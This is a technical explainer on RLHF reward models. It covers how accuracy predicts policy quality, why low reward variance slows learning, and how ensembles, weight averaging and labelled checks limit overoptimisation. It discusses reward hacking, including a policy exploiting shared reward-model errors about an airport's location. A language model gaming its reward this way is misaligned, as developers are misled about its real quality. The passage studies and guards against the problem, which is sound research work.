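Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with 44 million parameters for five epochs on identical data, changing only the random seed. The model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimisation under best-of-N, while some with lower losses did. The five losses were close together, so this result mainly shows that developers can't use small differences in loss to pick the seed least prone to overoptimisation. Over a much wider range of losses, OpenAI's 2022 study found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data.

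Wen and colleagues tested accuracy more systematically. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. They treated each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench. They also measured the gain from optimising a policy against the proxy, as a share of the gain from optimising it against the gold model directly.

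The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was clearly useful, but proxies with nearly the same accuracy could produce quite different policies. With one gold model, the gold score barely fell under heavy optimisation, while with another it fell for almost every proxy. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent combinations. The PPO runs also omitted the penalty on drift that most real recipes include.

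Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to answer ambiguous factual questions, using a dataset with 3,853 training examples. Their reward models judged relevance, factuality or completeness, and the team saved versions at many points in training, with these accuracies:

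| Task | Accuracy of the reward models used for training | Accuracy of the model that judged the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range. The judges were hardly more accurate than the highest-scoring reward models. If the judges shared errors with those models, their judgments should have favoured the policies trained against them, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

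However, picking the single best policy from many runs is a weak test. If ten reward models were equally good for training policies, the most accurate would produce the best policy only one time in ten, and one of the moderately accurate ones would usually produce it by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture. Their results are decent evidence that the most accurate checkpoint isn't always the best for training a policy, but not that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

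### Why an accurate model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of a reward model's scores across the responses a policy writes to one prompt. This variance equals half the average squared score gap between two such responses. If it is close to zero, the policy gets almost no signal about which of its responses to favour.

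Suppose the policy is asked for a note to the neighbour. It writes a polite one 20% of the time, a blunt one 60% and a rambling one 20%, and almost never writes the threat. Reward model A ranks all four correctly, while reward model B swaps the blunt and rambling notes.

| Response | Probability | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 20% | 1 | 1.02 | 2.0 |
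| Blunt | 60% | 0.5 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Rambling | 20% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Threat | almost 0% | −2 | −3 | −1 |

A ranks all six pairs correctly and B ranks five, so their accuracies are 100% and 83%. But A mainly separates the threat from the three notes the policy actually writes and barely distinguishes those notes from each other, so its reward variance for this policy is 0.00004, compared with 0.6 for B.

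If the policy stores one adjustable number (a logit) per response, the gradient for each response is

its probability × (its score − the policy's average score).

For the polite note, the gradient is 0.2 × (1.02 − 1.01) = 0.002 with A and 0.2 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.3 with B. To get the initial rate of improvement, we multiply each response's gradient by its gradient for true quality and add the results. The rate is 0.0004 with A and 0.03 with B, so B, the less accurate model, improves the policy 75 times as fast at first.

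Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time the policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times longer. Their proof that an inaccurate model can beat a perfectly accurate one applies only to policies like the one above, which store a separate number for each response.

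Their main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by compressing the true reward without changing how it ranked responses. All the scores in the comparison were on the same scale.

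| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training a policy with the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

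The negative correlation for accuracy depends heavily on the compressed model, which no developer would build on purpose. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship varies with the reward models compared. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so comparing these models can't establish which matters more. The five models do show that accuracy on the dataset's responses can be misleading. The model trained only on the dataset was the most accurate of the five on the dataset's responses and the least accurate on the policy's. Models of this kind were poor for training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation.

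High variance in a reward model's rewards doesn't help if the model ranks responses wrongly. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in true reward. Which of the four models worked best depended on the policy.

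The speed advantage also fades with longer training, as the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and may then fall. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms, such as the standard version of GRPO, divide each response's reward by the spread among responses to the same prompt. In the example with the notes, this would remove most of A's disadvantage, but it would also amplify tiny differences that are only noise. Razin and colleagues' main experiments used an algorithm without this step, but some of their other experiments used GRPO.

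### When accuracy is informative

Accuracy is most informative for best-of-N sampling, where Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Each model's average result correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The models ranged from weak to strong, which tends to raise a correlation, so this figure doesn't show that a one-point lead is meaningful. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models that scored higher on its benchmark gave better best-of-N results in code and mathematics.

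For reinforcement learning, accuracy is more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing among good ones. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, those with low benchmark scores produced somewhat weaker policies. But models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about level with one trained by DPO on the same preferences. The exceptions were reward models from outside the policy's lineage and those trained on different prompts from the ones used in PPO. These produced poor results, which other benchmarks also failed to predict.

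Among the strongest reward models, the relationship between accuracy and policy quality can reverse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies after reinforcement learning. This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because when all the candidates score near the top of a benchmark, their remaining differences may reflect how well they fit that benchmark, while other properties determine how well they train a policy.

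How well accuracy predicts policy performance depends on the choice of test pairs. Wen and colleagues sorted several responses to each prompt by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, it was most predictive when they compared the best responses with middling ones, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error had almost no correlation with policy performance under either method.

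Sampling the test responses from the policy's starting model made no consistent difference in Wen and colleagues' experiments, which seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' results. This may be because Wen and colleagues' reward models differed in how many random label errors they had trained on, which probably lowers accuracy on all kinds of responses at once, while Razin and colleagues' models differed in which responses they had trained on. Real reward models often differ in which responses they trained on, so developers should still test them on the policy's own responses.

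### Ensembles and weight averaging

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates may get an ordinary score from the others. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and compared three ways to combine their scores. The first uses the mean, the second uses the lowest score, and the third uses

mean − λ × variance,

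where the variance measures how much the five models disagree and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Here is an invented example with λ = 0.5:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |
| Overrated by one model | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 4.8 | 1.80 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

The mean still favours the overrated response, while the other two methods choose the sound one.

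With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three methods raised the final gold score under best-of-N by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The mean still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, but the other two methods did not. In direct comparisons on the noisy data, the gold model scored the ensembles' choices higher about 58% of the time, which suggests a more modest benefit. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, this rose to 72–74% for the mean and the variance penalty.

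For PPO, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance between its members' scores reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty on drift (a weight of 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, and that larger penalty noticeably lowered the policy's final quality. An ensemble of four or five members gave most of the benefit.

An ensemble gives no protection against a mistake that all its members make. When Coste and colleagues asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model named the right one and then repeatedly said it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a more varied answer, but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city instead of about 14 miles south. The penalty doesn't catch this error because none of the five tiny reward models encodes the distance,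 so their scores will not disagree about it.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward models from the same pretraining run tend to share errors, so an ensemble whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seed offers limited protection against reward hacking. Ensembles with members from separate pretraining runs worked better but didn't eliminate reward hacking, and separate runs are too expensive for most teams. Using backbones from different developers is a cheaper way to get some variety, although members trained on the same preference pairs can still learn the same preference for length.

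An ensemble of five also needs five passes through a network for every response. *WARM* (Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, 2024) proposes averaging the weights of the reward models into a single model, which needs only one pass. If the members started from the same checkpoint and fine-tuning changed them only slightly, each score is roughly a linear function of the weights, so the averaged model's score is close to the mean of the members' scores. Features that every member learned survive the averaging, while a quirk that only one of the five learned shrinks to about a fifth of its size.

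Weight averaging doesn't work for unrelated backbones because their weights don't correspond, so it can't use the variety that helps ensembles most. It also gives no measure of disagreement, which makes it closer to averaging the members' rewards than to the more conservative methods. The members should start from the same reward head, because each backbone adapts to its own head during training and averaging members with different initial heads would combine mismatched weights.

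### Checks before training a policy

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest way to see which responses a reward model favours. A developer can sample 64 responses to each of 400 prompts, then show annotators the highest-scoring of the 64 next to the highest-scoring of the first 16, without saying which is which. If the reward model is still useful at this level of selection, annotators should prefer the best of 64 more than half the time. With 400 prompts, the 95% interval is about ±5 percentage points. A rate clearly below 50% is a sign of overoptimisation, and reading a few dozen of the highest-scoring responses will often reveal the cause.

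Reinforcement learning can produce responses that this check doesn't cover. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning move a policy by very different KL divergences, but that the relationship between proxy score and gold score is fairly similar for both. The average proxy score is therefore a better guide than KL divergence to whether the check still applies. If the trained policy's average score rises well above that of the best-of-64 responses, the policy has moved beyond what the annotators checked.

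Developers should then collect fresh labels on the policy's own outputs. They can take a checkpoint from early in reinforcement learning, sample two responses per prompt, ask annotators to choose between them, and measure the reward model's accuracy on these pairs. Some drop from the original validation accuracy is normal, partly because responses from one policy are often close in quality. If accuracy is near 50%, further training against this reward model is unlikely to help.

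The fresh pairs can also go into the training data for a new reward model. If developers retrain the reward model regularly so that the policy covers its total distance d in k equal stages, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning implies an extra gain of

β × d × log k.

If α is 1, β is 0.3 and d is 5, four stages would raise the gold score from 2.6 to 4.7. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which OpenAI's researchers had not tested, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

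Before reinforcement learning, a developer can measure the spread of a reward model's scores without labels by sampling eight responses per prompt from the SFT model, scoring them, and calculating the standard deviation for each prompt. To compare two reward models, the developer should first put their scores on the same scale, for example by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over a shared set of responses. Prompts where all eight scores are nearly equal will contribute little to training. If most prompts are like this, the reward model probably needs training on pairs of the policy's own responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on such pairs raised both the variance and the accuracy on the policy's responses.
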